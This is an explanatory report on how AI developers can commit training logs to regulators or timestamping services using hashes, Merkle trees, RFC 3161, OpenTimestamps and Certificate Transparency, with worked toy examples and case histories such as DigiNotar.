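# Committing AI training logs to outside parties while a run is under way

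## How training records can be written after the fact, and what a hash prevents

Committing a training log means sending a hash of the log, a short cryptographic fingerprint, to an outside party such as a regulator, an auditor or a timestamping service while the AI model is still being trained. The outside party cannot read the log from the hash. If the developer later hands over the log, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one sent earlier to check whether the log has changed since then. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020), written at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, set out an early version of this idea for AI training.

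Outside commitments are needed because questions about a training run can come after it has ended. Suppose a company releases a model in June, and in October a regulator asks how the company trained it. The regulator particularly wants to know whether the company used reinforcement learning to make the model act on its own over long tasks. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The company replies with a folder of files that it alone has controlled since the run.

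### What a training run leaves behind

The training record is everything that a run logs or saves. It starts with a configuration, a text file that specifies the model's architecture, the loss function (the quantity that training reduces), the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into changes to the model's weights), the random seeds and the data sources. Most teams also run an experiment tracker, a program that collects results during the run. MLflow, an open-source tracker, records each run's code version, start and end times, launching script, parameters and metrics. Some teams log in fine detail. For example, one component of the open-source training library OLMo-core sends every step's metrics to a tracker, according to *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.wandb*. The record also includes the order in which the run consumed its data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies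 of the weights, usually with the optimizer state needed to resume training.

Of these files, the configuration would give the regulator the most direct evidence, because a reinforcement learning run needs a reward function and a set of environments (code repositories, browsers, simulated offices) for the model to act in. Ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, needs neither. The step-by-step metrics are nearly as good. For a run on autonomous tasks, they would normally include a reward curve, and often the length of each attempt and the number of tools the model used. Data order also helps, because in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its own training text. The record would contain task prompts and transcripts, whereas a pretraining run has a fixed corpus.

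The checkpoints are the weakest evidence of how the model was trained. Berghoff points out that, in general, nobody can reliably infer from a network's final weights what happened during training. An evaluator can test whether the model completes long tasks alone, but the model might have learned that by reinforcement or by imitating transcripts of other systems doing such tasks.

The most informative files are also the easiest to alter, which is a problem for the regulator. A configuration is a few kilobytes of text, while a large model's checkpoint can run to terabytes and would take a great deal of real training to fake plausibly.

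### Backfilling

Backfilling means writing or altering records after the event and presenting them as made at the time. It takes no special skill, because the common trackers let users edit records later. Weights & Biases (W&B) sells a widely used tracker, and its help page *Export data* gives sample code for changing a finished run. One example sets the accuracy of a past run to 0.9. Others upload a new file to a finished run or delete all of its files with a given extension. W&B's *How do I update run config, tags, and notes* covers changing the configuration, name and notes without running the experiment again.

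The dates in a log can also be falsified. A program that sends a metric to MLflow can supply the time of the measurement, and MLflow uses the system clock only if the program leaves that field empty. Databricks offers a hosted version of MLflow, and its *Log Metric* shows that the sender fills in the timestamp and step number there too. Databricks' *Update* shows that a later call can reset a run's status and end time. A script could therefore send ten thousand rows this afternoon, all dated last March, and the result would look like a loss curve from March. A hosted service may keep access logs that contradict those dates. But a developer can also run the tracker on its own machines, and MLflow's sample code stores everything in a single local database file, which an ordinary database program can edit.

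Most such edits are innocent. In the W&B forum thread *Can you edit config of a run after it finishes?*, a user named aceticia asked how to correct some finished runs whose settings an outdated script had ignored, and conceded that this was "a very bad practice". A forum member replied with a link to the instructions. So even where a tracker leaves some sign of a later edit, the edit alone is little evidence of dishonesty. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a worse case, in which somebody removes, edits or regenerates logs after training and leaves no evidence of the change.

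### What a hash does

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one bit gives a different one. SHA-256, which most systems in this field use, produces 32 bytes whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of weights. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2012), the US federal standard for these functions, gives the purpose of a hash as detecting whether a message has changed since the hash was computed. NIST, the American standards institute that publishes the standard, calls the functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given hash, or to find two different messages with the same hash.

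A developer makes a commitment by giving a recipient the hash of some data before revealing the data itself. The developer opens the commitment by revealing the data later, so that the recipient can hash it and compare the two hashes. If the developer never opens the commitment, the recipient learns only that some data existed.

The parties have to agree on exactly how to write the data down, because the same settings in a different order give a different hash. In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype that keeps a tamper-evident ledger of training. They fix the order of the fields and round the weights to eight decimal places before hashing.

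### Four log rows worked by hand

Training produces many log rows, and a Merkle tree lets a recipient check one of them without receiving the rest. The developer hashes each row, hashes those hashes together in pairs, and keeps pairing and hashing the results until a single value, the root, remains. The developer sends the recipient only the root.

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. The example log has four rows from a reinforcement learning run, with mean rewards of 0.12, 0.31, 0.58 and 0.71 at steps 1000, 2000, 3000 and 4000. Each row becomes a number, the thousands of steps followed by the reward in hundredths, which gives 112, 231, 358 and 471. The toy hash squares a number, divides by 997 and keeps the remainder. For the first row, 112 squared is 12,544, which leaves a remainder of 580. To join two hashes, such as 580 and 520 from the first two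 rows, we write them side by side as 580520 and apply the same rule.

Months later, the developer wants to claim that no reinforcement learning took place around step 3000, so it changes the reward there from 0.58 to 0.00. The row becomes 300.

| | Original log | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of step 1000 | 580 | 580 |
| Hash of step 2000 | 520 | 520 |
| Hash of step 3000 | 548 | 270 |
| Hash of step 4000 | 507 | 507 |
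| Node above steps 1000 and 2000 | 966 | 966 |
| Node above steps 3000 and 4000 | 721 | 706 |
| Root | 569 | 897 |

The recipient has held the hash 569 since the week of the run. The edited log hashes to 897, so the recipient knows it is not the log used to make the commitment.

The tree also lets the developer reveal some rows without the others. To show the regulator only the row at step 3000, the developer reveals that row and the hashes 507 and 966. The regulator hashes the row to get 548, joins it with 507 to get 721, and joins 966 with 721 to get 569. In a tree of a million rows, the developer would need to supply 20 hashes, because the number of hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of rows.

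A hash chain does a similar job for records that arrive one after another. Each link is the hash of the previous link together with the new row, $h_t = H(h_{t-1} \,\|\, \text{row}_t)$, where the bars mean writing the two side by side. On the same four rows, with the toy hash of the first row as the first link, the chain runs 580, 529, 407, 477. After the edit it runs 580, 529, 482, 944. Every link from the altered row onward changes, so the latest link commits the developer to the whole history. Xu and colleagues begin their chain with a commitment to the model's initial weights. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, they add an entry with the step number, the batch of documents, the evaluation metrics and a commitment to the new weights. The drawback is that a regulator checking the row at step 3000 against the last link also needs the row at step 4000, and in a long run would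 need every later row.

Neither structure helps while the developer controls it. A developer who edits the row at step 3000 can recompute every later link, and the new chain will be consistent. The same problem affects CloudTrail, Amazon's service for logging activity in its cloud. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for audit trails of AI agents, notes that CloudTrail's hashes protect a customer who trusts Amazon, but not when the log's operator is a party to the dispute. A developer under investigation is in that position, so the hash has to be stored somewhere the developer cannot change it.

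### Binding, hiding and the salt

A commitment has to bind the developer, so that they cannot later substitute different data, and hide the data from the recipient until the developer reveals it. It is binding if it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. The toy hash is not binding, because 358 and 639 both hash to 548, and with only 997 possible outputs a forger could find a convenient substitute within minutes. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible outputs, which makes such a search impractical.

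A hash does not always hide its input. Nobody can run a hash function backward, but a recipient can guess the input, hash the guess and compare the results. Guessing the contents of a checkpoint is hopeless, but guessing a configuration file can be feasible. Suppose the file matches a public template except for ten settings, each with eight plausible values. That makes about 1.1 billion candidate files, which one graphics processor could hash within minutes. If the only unknown is whether a reinforcement learning setting is on or off, the recipient has to hash only two files.

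To stop a recipient from confirming guesses about a file's contents, the developer can add a long random value, called a salt (or nonce), to the file before hashing it. The recipient would then have to guess the salt as well. The developer keeps the salt and reveals it with the file at the opening. If the salt is lost, the commitment can never be opened. Digital credentials on the internet use the same method. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, a standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, lets a person show one item of a signed document and withhold the others. A draft published by the internet's standards body, IETF's *SD-JWT* (2025), explains that the salt guards against verifiers who guess the withheld values.

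A log needs a separate salt for every row. Without one, the regulator in the partial opening above could work out a row that the developer never opened. It received 507, the hash of the row at step 4000, and by trying the hundred possible rewards from 0.00 to 0.99 it would find that only 0.71 gives 507. Berghoff writes that the intermediate hashes in a tree leak nothing about the training data, but this is true only if nobody can guess the data. Xu and colleagues salt their commitments to the model's weights, but their data tree uses plain hashes of documents, so anyone with a copy of a document could recognize its hash.

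### The 2020 proposal for neural networks

Berghoff's concern was poisoning, an attack in which somebody slips crafted examples into the training data to manipulate the model. The proposal puts into one hash tree everything that another party would need to repeat the training exactly:

- the architecture, with the number and size of the layers
- the loss function, optimization method, random seeds and other settings
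- a hash of every item of training data
- the order in which training used the items
- the initial weights, and in a fuller version the weights and optimizer state at each checkpoint

The developer signs the root. A verifier can then repeat the training from these inputs and compare the result with the finished model, or do the same only for stretches between checkpoints. A later section covers this method, called re-execution.

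Berghoff's scheme lacks two things the regulator needs. Its list covers training on a fixed data set, so it leaves out the reward function, the environment and the transcripts that a model generates while it learns, which would also have to become leaves of the tree. The scheme has the developer sign the root and answer requests later, but does not specify when the developer must send the root to an outside party. A developer who has sent the root to nobody can edit the records, build a new tree and sign that one. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme in which a committee audits a training provider, closes part of this gap by publishing the roots of the initial model and the data set, along with the training rule, before training starts.

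The contents of a leaf matter as much as when the root is sent out. Berghoff stores a hash of each data item, whereas the data set's root in the training ledger of Xu and colleagues covers a list of document identifiers. Unless those identifiers depend on the text, a developer could replace a document's text without changing the root.

### Unchanged, true and complete

A root hash that a recipient received at time T supports only the claim that nobody has changed the record since T. People tend to assume it also shows that the record was true at T and that it is complete.

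A hash received at time T can show that a log has not changed since T, but only if the recipient can prove when the hash arrived, which is what timestamping services are for. The dates inside the log don't prove when it was written, because the developer entered them. The hash also can't reveal changes made before T. Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could anchor the final fingerprint of a run on a blockchain, a public ledger that is very hard to rewrite. That fingerprint includes the finished weights, so it can't exist until training is over. A developer who sends one hash at the end of a four-month run has had four months to rewrite the early rows. Sending a hash every day during the run cuts that to at most a day.

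A matching hash does not show that the logged values were true. If the developer had logged a reward of 0.00 at step 3000 in the first place, the root would have been 897 from the beginning and every later check would succeed. Xu and colleagues say that their ledger establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the training computation was correct. Their auditor recomputes the data root, replays the chain, compares the initial and final weights with the committed ones, and looks for inconsistencies among the recorded metrics. A developer who falsified the log consistently from the start would pass all of these checks. Detecting the false values would take other evidence, such as re-execution from a committed checkpoint.

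Completeness is the hardest of the three for a regulator who asks about reinforcement learning, because "we did not do it" is a claim about everything the company did. The developer could log the reinforcement learning stage in a second tracker and never hash it, and the four rows in the example would still open correctly. Comparing the end of the record with the released model gives some protection. If the hash of the last committed checkpoint differs from the hash of the released weights, saved in the same format, then the model changed after the log ended, and the regulator can ask how.

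## Timestamping services

A regulator that holds the root of a training log may one day have to prove to a court when it received the root. A timestamping service can supply that proof by certifying that some data existed at a certain time. The service receives only a hash, so it never sees the data. Nobody can create data to fit a hash that already exists, so if the service had the hash at noon on 3 March, the data existed by then.

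Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, started from a cruder arrangement, a "digital safety-deposit box". The client sends the whole document, and the service notes the date and keeps a copy. They found four faults with it:

- The service, or an eavesdropper, can read the document.
- Long documents are expensive to send and store.
- The service might lose the copy or misdate it.
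- The service might conspire with the client and lie about the date.

A training record contains trade secrets and terabytes of checkpoints, so it is too sensitive and too large for the deposit box. Sending only a hash solves both problems. If the service also signs the hash together with the date, the client can immediately check that both are right, and the service no longer needs to store anything. The service could still be dishonest, and the designs below handle that risk very differently.

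### An authority signs the hash and the time

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the internet standard for signed timestamps, RFC 3161. The service in this standard is a time-stamping authority. It holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign, and anyone can check its signatures with the matching public key. A stamp takes five steps:

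1. The developer hashes the data and sends the authority the hash and the name of the hash function, often with a random number.
2. The authority checks that it recognizes the function and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash any further.
3. The authority writes a token containing the hash, a serial number, the time and the policy under which it works. It copies in the random number, so that the developer can recognize a fresh reply.
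4. The authority signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
5. The developer checks the token against the request and stores it.

A regulator can later verify the stamp by hashing the log, comparing the result with the hash in the token, and then checking the token's signature. The token does not name whoever requested it, so the developer should include its name and the run's name in the data before hashing it.

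Everyone who relies on the token has to trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its care of the key. Haber and Stornetta had already pointed out that a signature does not stop a service from issuing a false date. Anyone who steals the key can also backdate tokens, so Adams and colleagues warn that after a leak nobody can trust any token signed with that key, even one issued years earlier. They suggest that the authority keep an audit trail of every token it issues, which may help to separate genuine tokens from forged ones, or that the client get tokens from two authorities.

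An orderly closure does less damage. The authority revokes its certificate, which ties its public key to its name, and records the reason. Tokens issued before the revocation then stay valid. If the authority omits the reason, all its tokens become invalid.

The time in a token is precise to the second or better, and the token can include a margin of error. The standard sets no price for tokens. A developer that stamps one hash an hour for 120 days needs 2,880 tokens, and it could use each token for several runs by combining their logs in one Merkle tree.

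### Linked stamps and a newspaper

Haber and Stornetta's answer to the dishonest service was to make each certificate depend on the one before. The client who makes the $n$th request receives a signed certificate

$$C_n = (n,\ t_n,\ \mathrm{id}_n,\ y_n,\ L_n), \qquad L_n = (t_{n-1},\ \mathrm{id}_{n-1},\ y_{n-1},\ H(L_{n-1})).$$

Here $t_n$ is the time, $\mathrm{id}_n$ the client's number and $y_n$ the client's hash. The link $L_n$ contains the time, client number and client hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous link. When the next request comes in, the service tells this client who made it.

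Suppose that in October a developer and the service conspire to stamp an altered log with a date in March. The client who made the next request in March holds a certificate containing a hash that doesn't match the altered log, so a suspicious regulator could detect the fraud by asking for that certificate. To avoid detection, the conspirators would have to invent a chain of later certificates longer than the regulator is willing to check. Dating a record in the future also fails, because the certificate would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet.

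The scheme depends on other clients keeping their certificates and answering challengers. It also places a record only between its neighbours in the queue, so it needs many clients to give a precise time. Haber and Stornetta reduced the dependence on any single client by linking each request to several others. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) combined requests into Merkle trees and proposed printing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so changing the printed root afterwards would be very difficult. To prove its document's date, a client then needs only the document, the newspaper and the hashes on the path to the root, which total 640 bytes on a day with a million requests.

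Once the root is in print, nobody has to trust the service. A leaked key is of little use to a forger, because the links fix the order of the stamps even without signatures. If the service closes, every stamp under a printed root can still be checked. In a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta write that the security depends on one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values.

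Publishing the root in a newspaper proves a record's date only to within a day if there is no other evidence. Until the root goes to press, a dishonest service could add a record backdated to that morning. Anyone who wants a more precise time has to save the roots of shorter periods as the service broadcasts them. A message on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994) described plans for a service that would close its trees at intervals of less than a minute. Each stamp costs little because all the clients share one newspaper advertisement.

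### A root in a public blockchain

OpenTimestamps replaces the newspaper with the blockchain of the digital currency Bitcoin. About six times an hour, the computers that maintain Bitcoin add a block of transactions to a public record. Each block has a short header containing the hash of the previous header, the Merkle root of the block's transactions and an approximate time. Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, announced a public test version of OpenTimestamps in 2016. It works as follows:

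1. The developer's program adds a random value to the log's hash, hashes the result and sends it to two public servers.
2. Every second, each server joins the hashes it has received into a Merkle tree and passes the root to a calendar server, which promises to get it into Bitcoin.
3. The calendar server gathers many such roots into one and writes that root into a single Bitcoin transaction.
4. A few hours later, the developer's program downloads the path from its own hash to the block header and saves it in a small proof file.

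A regulator checks the proof by recomputing the hashes along the path and comparing the result with the block header in its own copy of the Bitcoin blockchain.

With a blockchain timestamp, no single party can forge the date, and there is no authority's signing key to leak. The regulator still has to trust that the network as a whole has not rewritten its history or misdated the block. In *Distributed Ledger Time-Stamp* (2026), Cisbani, Ribaudo and Damiano explain that a block becomes practically immutable once six more follow it, which takes about an hour. Block times are approximate, though, and Todd estimates that they are very likely accurate to within two or three hours and almost certainly to within a day.

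According to OpenTimestamps' *A timestamping proof standard*, the calendar servers are free and require no registration, and anyone can bypass them by paying Bitcoin's transaction fee. The number of records hardly affects the cost. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* describes how Todd stamped all 750 million files of the Internet Archive, a public digital library. If the servers close, only developers who have not yet downloaded their complete proofs lose anything.

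### What EU law makes of a timestamp

According to the Cypherpunks message, no court was known to have tested the service as of 1994. In the European Union, Article 41 of *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, now bars courts from rejecting a timestamp merely because it is electronic or because it is not "qualified". The law also presumes that a qualified timestamp's date is accurate and that the data has not changed, so anyone who disputes the date has to produce evidence against it. With an ordinary timestamp, the party relying on it has to persuade the court that the method works.

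A qualified timestamp must bind the time to the data in a way that reasonably prevents undetected changes to the data. Its time source must be accurate and linked to Coordinated Universal Time, and it must carry an advanced electronic signature or seal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) took effect in October 2025 and lists technical standards for timestamping authorities. Authorities that follow these standards are presumed to comply. The authorities must support RFC 3161 requests over a secure web connection, keep the signing key inside a certified device, commission a penetration test every year and have a plan for closing down. These duties address the main weaknesses of a signed token, which are that the signing key may leak or the service may be abandoned.

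An OpenTimestamps proof is admissible, but it does not get the presumption because it carries no signature from a qualified provider. Bitcoin also does not count as a qualified electronic ledger, a separate category in EU law. The Commission's rules of December 2025, reproduced in *eIDAS*, require such a ledger to have a provider responsible for it and users who sign their records with qualified certificates, and Bitcoin has neither.

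### Stamping a run every hour

At the end of each hour, the developer closes a file containing that hour's metrics, any configuration changes and the hash of any new checkpoint. It adds the run's name, the hour's number and the previous hour's root, salts the rows, computes a new root and sends only that root to the service. Including the previous root matters most with OpenTimestamps, because the error in Bitcoin's clock is longer than an hour, so block times alone could not show the order of neighbouring stamps. A later section covers how often to do this and in what detail.

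With every design the developer must keep the log files exactly as they were, byte for byte, and the salts. It also has to keep some evidence specific to the design. For a run in 2026 and a court case in 2036, the differences look like this:

| | RFC 3161 token | Linked stamp with printed root | OpenTimestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra evidence the developer keeps | Token, the authority's certificate and lists of revoked certificates | Stamp and its path to the printed root | Completed proof file |
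| What the court needs in 2036 | Grounds to believe that the key was safe | A library copy of the newspaper | Bitcoin's block headers |
| What the court can establish | The log existed by a given second, if the authority was honest | The log existed by the day of printing | The log existed by a given time, give or take a few hours |

A signing key can expire within ten years. Cisbani and colleagues say a signed token can usually be checked for at most 20 years, partly because certificates expire and partly because authorities have to pay to keep the checking service running. They propose storing blockchain proofs inside RFC 3161 tokens, so that one file would record the precise time and stay checkable for longer. The proposal is still a draft, but a developer can get much the same protection today by sending each root to both a qualified authority and OpenTimestamps.

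The older remedy is to timestamp the evidence again before the original method fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected a mistake in the 1991 version, which renewed only the certificate. If someone later broke the hash function, they could find a different document that fits the old hash, and the renewed certificate would appear to prove the forgery's date. The new timestamp therefore has to cover the document and its certificate together. For a training run, this means reading every stored checkpoint again and hashing it with the newer function, which a developer can't do if it has deleted its checkpoints.

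### No younger than the stamp

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but the record could be much older. Haber and Stornetta wrote that in general a timestamp should count only as evidence that nobody has backdated the document. A developer could invent a reward curve in February, cut it into hourly pieces and get a genuine stamp for each piece on schedule throughout March.

Bayer and colleagues explain that a record can be shown to come after a given moment only if it includes something nobody could have predicted before then. A regulator could send the developer a fresh random number each morning and require it in that day's log. This would prove that the developer assembled the file that day, but the developer could still paste the number above rows it had invented weeks earlier. To rule this out, the number would have to affect the training itself, for example by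 setting the order of the next day's data, and somebody would have to rerun part of that day's training to confirm that it did.

A timestamp also can't show that a record is the only version. Todd gives the example of a colleague who denies having written something in a chat a year ago. A stamped chat log does not settle the argument, because someone who foresaw the dispute could have stamped two conflicting logs. Similarly, a developer could stamp a true log and a sanitized one every hour and later produce whichever suited it. RFC 3161 tokens do not identify the client and OpenTimestamps does not register its users, so the regulator could not find the other series by asking the service. Haber and Stornetta's certificates include a client number, but a developer could sign up under two names.

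Haber and Stornetta argued that routine stamping is still useful when a company cannot yet know which of its documents will incriminate it, because the stamps are already in place by the time it finds out. That argument holds for details of training that nobody thought important during the run. It is much weaker for reinforcement learning on autonomous tasks, because a developer who expects to be asked about it has a reason to prepare a second, false log from the first day.

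Before the run begins, the regulator and the developer can agree on one numbered series of hashes that the developer sends straight to the regulator. This makes a second log harder to use, because any log the developer presents later must match that series. Public logs, such as those in the next section, let more people check that nobody has swapped or removed an entry.

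## Certificate Transparency and the logs modelled on it

The largest public logs built on Merkle trees record website certificates. A certificate is a signed file that ties a website's name to a public key. Browsers use it to check that they have reached the real site and to encrypt the connection. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these files, and a browser accepts a certificate for any site from any authority on its list. Before 2013, an authority could issue a false certificate without anybody outside finding out. Certificate Transparency (CT) changed that by getting authorities to enter certificates in public logs as they issue them. CT is the closest working precedent for committing training records to outside parties.

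### The DigiNotar breach

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written by staff of Fox-IT, a security firm that investigated the breach, reconstructs what happened. The intruder got into the company's network on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the intrusion. On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had missed. Attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

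Fox-IT never established how many false certificates existed. It listed 531, but it also found serial numbers on the servers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. The log files were on servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They concluded that suspicious entries were weak evidence of what had happened, and that a lack of them did not show that nothing had happened. A regulator who receives a training log from the developer's own servers has the same problem, because the developer could have altered the log.

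*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that an independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year against the European standard for certificate authorities, but the audits had not helped. According to De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)*, browser makers and others blocked every certificate the company had issued because nobody could find all the false ones, and DigiNotar went bankrupt.

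### How a certificate gets into a log

A team led by Google designed CT in response to such failures. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, set out the original design, which engineers call RFC 6962. An authority that wants to issue a certificate today goes through these steps:

1. The authority sends a near-final version of the certificate, called a precertificate, to two or more logs.
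2. Each log's operator checks that the certificate comes from a recognized authority, which keeps out spam, and immediately returns a signed timestamp. With this signature the operator promises to add the certificate to its log within a fixed time, which was 24 hours in the older logs.
3. The authority puts the signed timestamps into the finished certificate, so that a browser can check them when it connects to the site.
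4. The operator adds the new entries to its Merkle tree and signs the new root, together with the time and the number of entries.

The browser checks only the signatures on the timestamps, because looking in the log would slow down the connection. A dishonest operator could therefore sign a timestamp and never add the certificate. To catch this, anyone who has seen the timestamp can later ask the operator for an inclusion proof, which is the list of hashes needed to get from one entry up to the signed root. The proof works like the opening of a single log row in the first section. In a log with five billion entries, it contains at most 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

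The fixed time matters because a false certificate can do harm until it appears in the log. In *Maximum Merge Delay*, a discussion on a public mailing list, one participant pointed out that RFC 6962 is inconsistent about what must happen by the deadline. The operator must at least sign a root that covers the certificate, but it is unclear whether it must also publish that root. A rule for training commitments would have to settle this, since a root that nobody else has seen does not bind the operator.

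### Proving that old entries are unchanged

In CT, an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in today's log, and a separate consistency proof shows that all of yesterday's entries are still there.

Suppose a public log holds the four rows from the first section, and a reader saves its root, 569. The operator then adds rows for steps 5000 and 6000, with rewards of 0.78 and 0.80, encoded as 578 and 680. The toy hash turns these into 89 and 789, and joining the two gives 490. Joining 569 with 490 gives the new root, 332.

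To prove that the first four rows are unchanged, the operator sends the reader one number, 490. The reader joins it to the saved 569, gets 332 and compares this with the new signed root. If the operator had changed the reward at step 3000 to 0.00, the new root would be 208. The operator would then need to find a number that gives 208 when joined to 569, which is possible with the toy hash but not with SHA-256.

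The proof needs more hashes when the old log does not fill a complete branch of the tree, but for a log of five billion entries it never needs more than 34. A reader can therefore check, without downloading the log, that it has only grown.

Laurie and colleagues write that the logs rely on interested parties, such as the owners of domain names, to look for false certificates, which the logs do not detect themselves. Programs called monitors do this by downloading every new entry, checking that the entries produce the signed root, and looking for certificates that their users did not request. SSLMate, a company that sells monitoring, keeps the contents of every CT log in a 51-terabyte database, according to the blog post *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*.

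### Different logs for different readers

Inclusion and consistency proofs do not prevent a log's operator from showing different logs to different people. A developer that ran its own public log of training records could show a regulator the true rewards and everyone else false ones. Each version would be a valid tree with its own history, so every proof would succeed. The two groups could discover the fraud only by comparing roots.

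RFC 6962's solution is for everyone who audits a log to exchange the signed roots they have received, which engineers call gossip. If two different signed roots exist for the same number of entries, the operator's signatures on them prove the fraud. The RFC leaves the details of this exchange to a later document.

A witness is a party, independent of the operator, that stores the log's latest root and length. When the operator wants to publish a new root, it sends the witness a consistency proof from the stored root to the new one. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the new root and stores it in place of the old one. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. An honest witness will not sign roots for two conflicting histories, because the second would fail the consistency check.

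If there are $n$ witnesses and readers require $k$ signatures, two conflicting roots can both be accepted only if at least $2k - n$ witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. With four required signatures, three would have to be dishonest, but the log stops if two witnesses go offline.

A witness never needs to read the entries, so it could know nothing about a developer's model and still confirm that nobody has rewritten the training log.

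Chrome requires certificates to have signed timestamps from at least two different log operators, rather than witness signatures, so both operators would have to cooperate to hide a false certificate from monitors. *Chrome Removes “One Google Log” Requirement from Its CT Policy* (Ristić, 2022) explains that Google originally required every certificate to be in at least one log that Google ran because there were few operators. Chrome began auditing signed timestamps itself in 2021, and Google dropped this rule in April 2022.

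### Why authorities log everything

Authorities log their certificates because browsers reject those without proof of logging. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires signed timestamps from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. For years Chrome did not treat an unlogged certificate as a violation by the authority. The policy says that such certificates "will simply fail to validate". Visitors could not open a website normally if it used one, so authorities had little reason to sell them.

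Google introduced the rule in stages, starting in 2015 with extended validation certificates, an expensive type with extra identity checks. On 1 June 2016, Chrome began to reject new certificates from the authority Symantec if they were not logged. All new certificates issued after 30 April 2018 had to be logged, according to *Certificate Transparency*, a page of Google's browser documentation. Apple's Safari enforces similar rules, as the desktop version of Firefox has since February 2025.

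Chrome began requiring certificate authorities to log certificates only in 2026. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, a version of Chrome's rules dated 15 June 2026 requires authorities to log every precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert, a large authority, announced that it would log all its public certificates, including test certificates, from 1 June.

Honest mistakes can also lead to rejection. Andrew (2025) warned on the CT policy mailing list in December that ten authorities had issued certificates that relied on timestamps from logs Apple had not yet accepted. Those certificates might not work on Apple devices, even though their issuers had logged them.

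### The operating record

The best-known false certificate that the logs exposed came from Symantec. In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had not requested, which Symantec's staff had created as a test. Symantec turned out to have issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, and Google responded with the special rule of June 2016. Google found this certificate in a public list, whereas Fox-IT had needed access to DigiNotar's servers to find false certificates.

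The logs are of little use to a site owner who does not watch them. In 2023 somebody intercepted connections to jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, using certificates the service had not requested. A message on the *certificate-transparency* mailing list noted that CT would not have alerted the users, because the certificates were correctly logged. A browser can check that a certificate is logged, but not whether the site's owner requested it.

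Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) counted more than a dozen log services in June 2025, most of them run by certificate authorities. Let's Encrypt is a nonprofit certificate authority that runs logs. Each service usually divides its log by the expiry dates of the certificates. On 14 July 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, showed 5.51 billion entries in one such part, Nimbus2026, which was growing by about 610,000 an hour. That is about 170 a second, roughly as many as a training run would add in a week if its developer logged one root an hour.

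*SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), a report by TechnologyChecker.io, gives a total of 17.98 billion records for July to September 2026, based on Cloudflare's data. The number of certificates is much lower because authorities often log both the precertificate and the finished certificate.

Certificate Transparency is more concentrated than the number of log services suggests. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that five organizations hold most of the entries: Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo. In April 2026, Valsorda's *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* showed that only Let's Encrypt spread its certificates evenly over the accepted logs. DigiCert, for example, used Google's logs and its own. Chrome's requirement of two log operators keeps this from being a weakness.

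Logs also fail. Replying to Suvorov's March 2026 mailing-list post *Static CT Logs*, Cloudflare's Luke Valenta said that Chrome had rejected the company's Raio logs, which used a new format, after availability problems that Cloudflare could not explain. The failure did no lasting damage to other sites, because certificate authorities could use other operators' logs. If a single regulator kept the training log, there would be no other log to use.

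### The new log format

The old logs answered every query from a live database. As the logs grew to billions of entries, monitors reading them quickly could overload the database, so operators limited the number of queries. These limits were a serious fault because the purpose of CT is to let people read the logs.

In the new format, the Static CT API, the operator publishes the log as ordinary files, called tiles, each with 256 entries. Monitors download the files, and content delivery networks, which keep copies of web files around the world, can share the load. Sunlight, the software Let's Encrypt uses for such logs, adds a certificate to the tree before it returns the signed timestamp, so the operator does not have to promise to add it later. Chrome requires logs in the new format to include a certificate within one minute, according to *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api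 logs*.

The move to the new log format has been quick. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and planned to shut them down on 28 February 2026 (Aas, 2025). Chrome at first required at least one timestamp from an old-format log as a precaution. Its CT team proposed dropping this requirement in November 2025 (DeBlasio, 2025, *Discussion*), and Chrome's current policy no longer contains it. Apple still had the requirement in April 2026. According to the statistics report, new-format logs held 39% of all records in the third quarter of 2026, up from 24% a year earlier, although part of the increase comes from changes in what Cloudflare collects.

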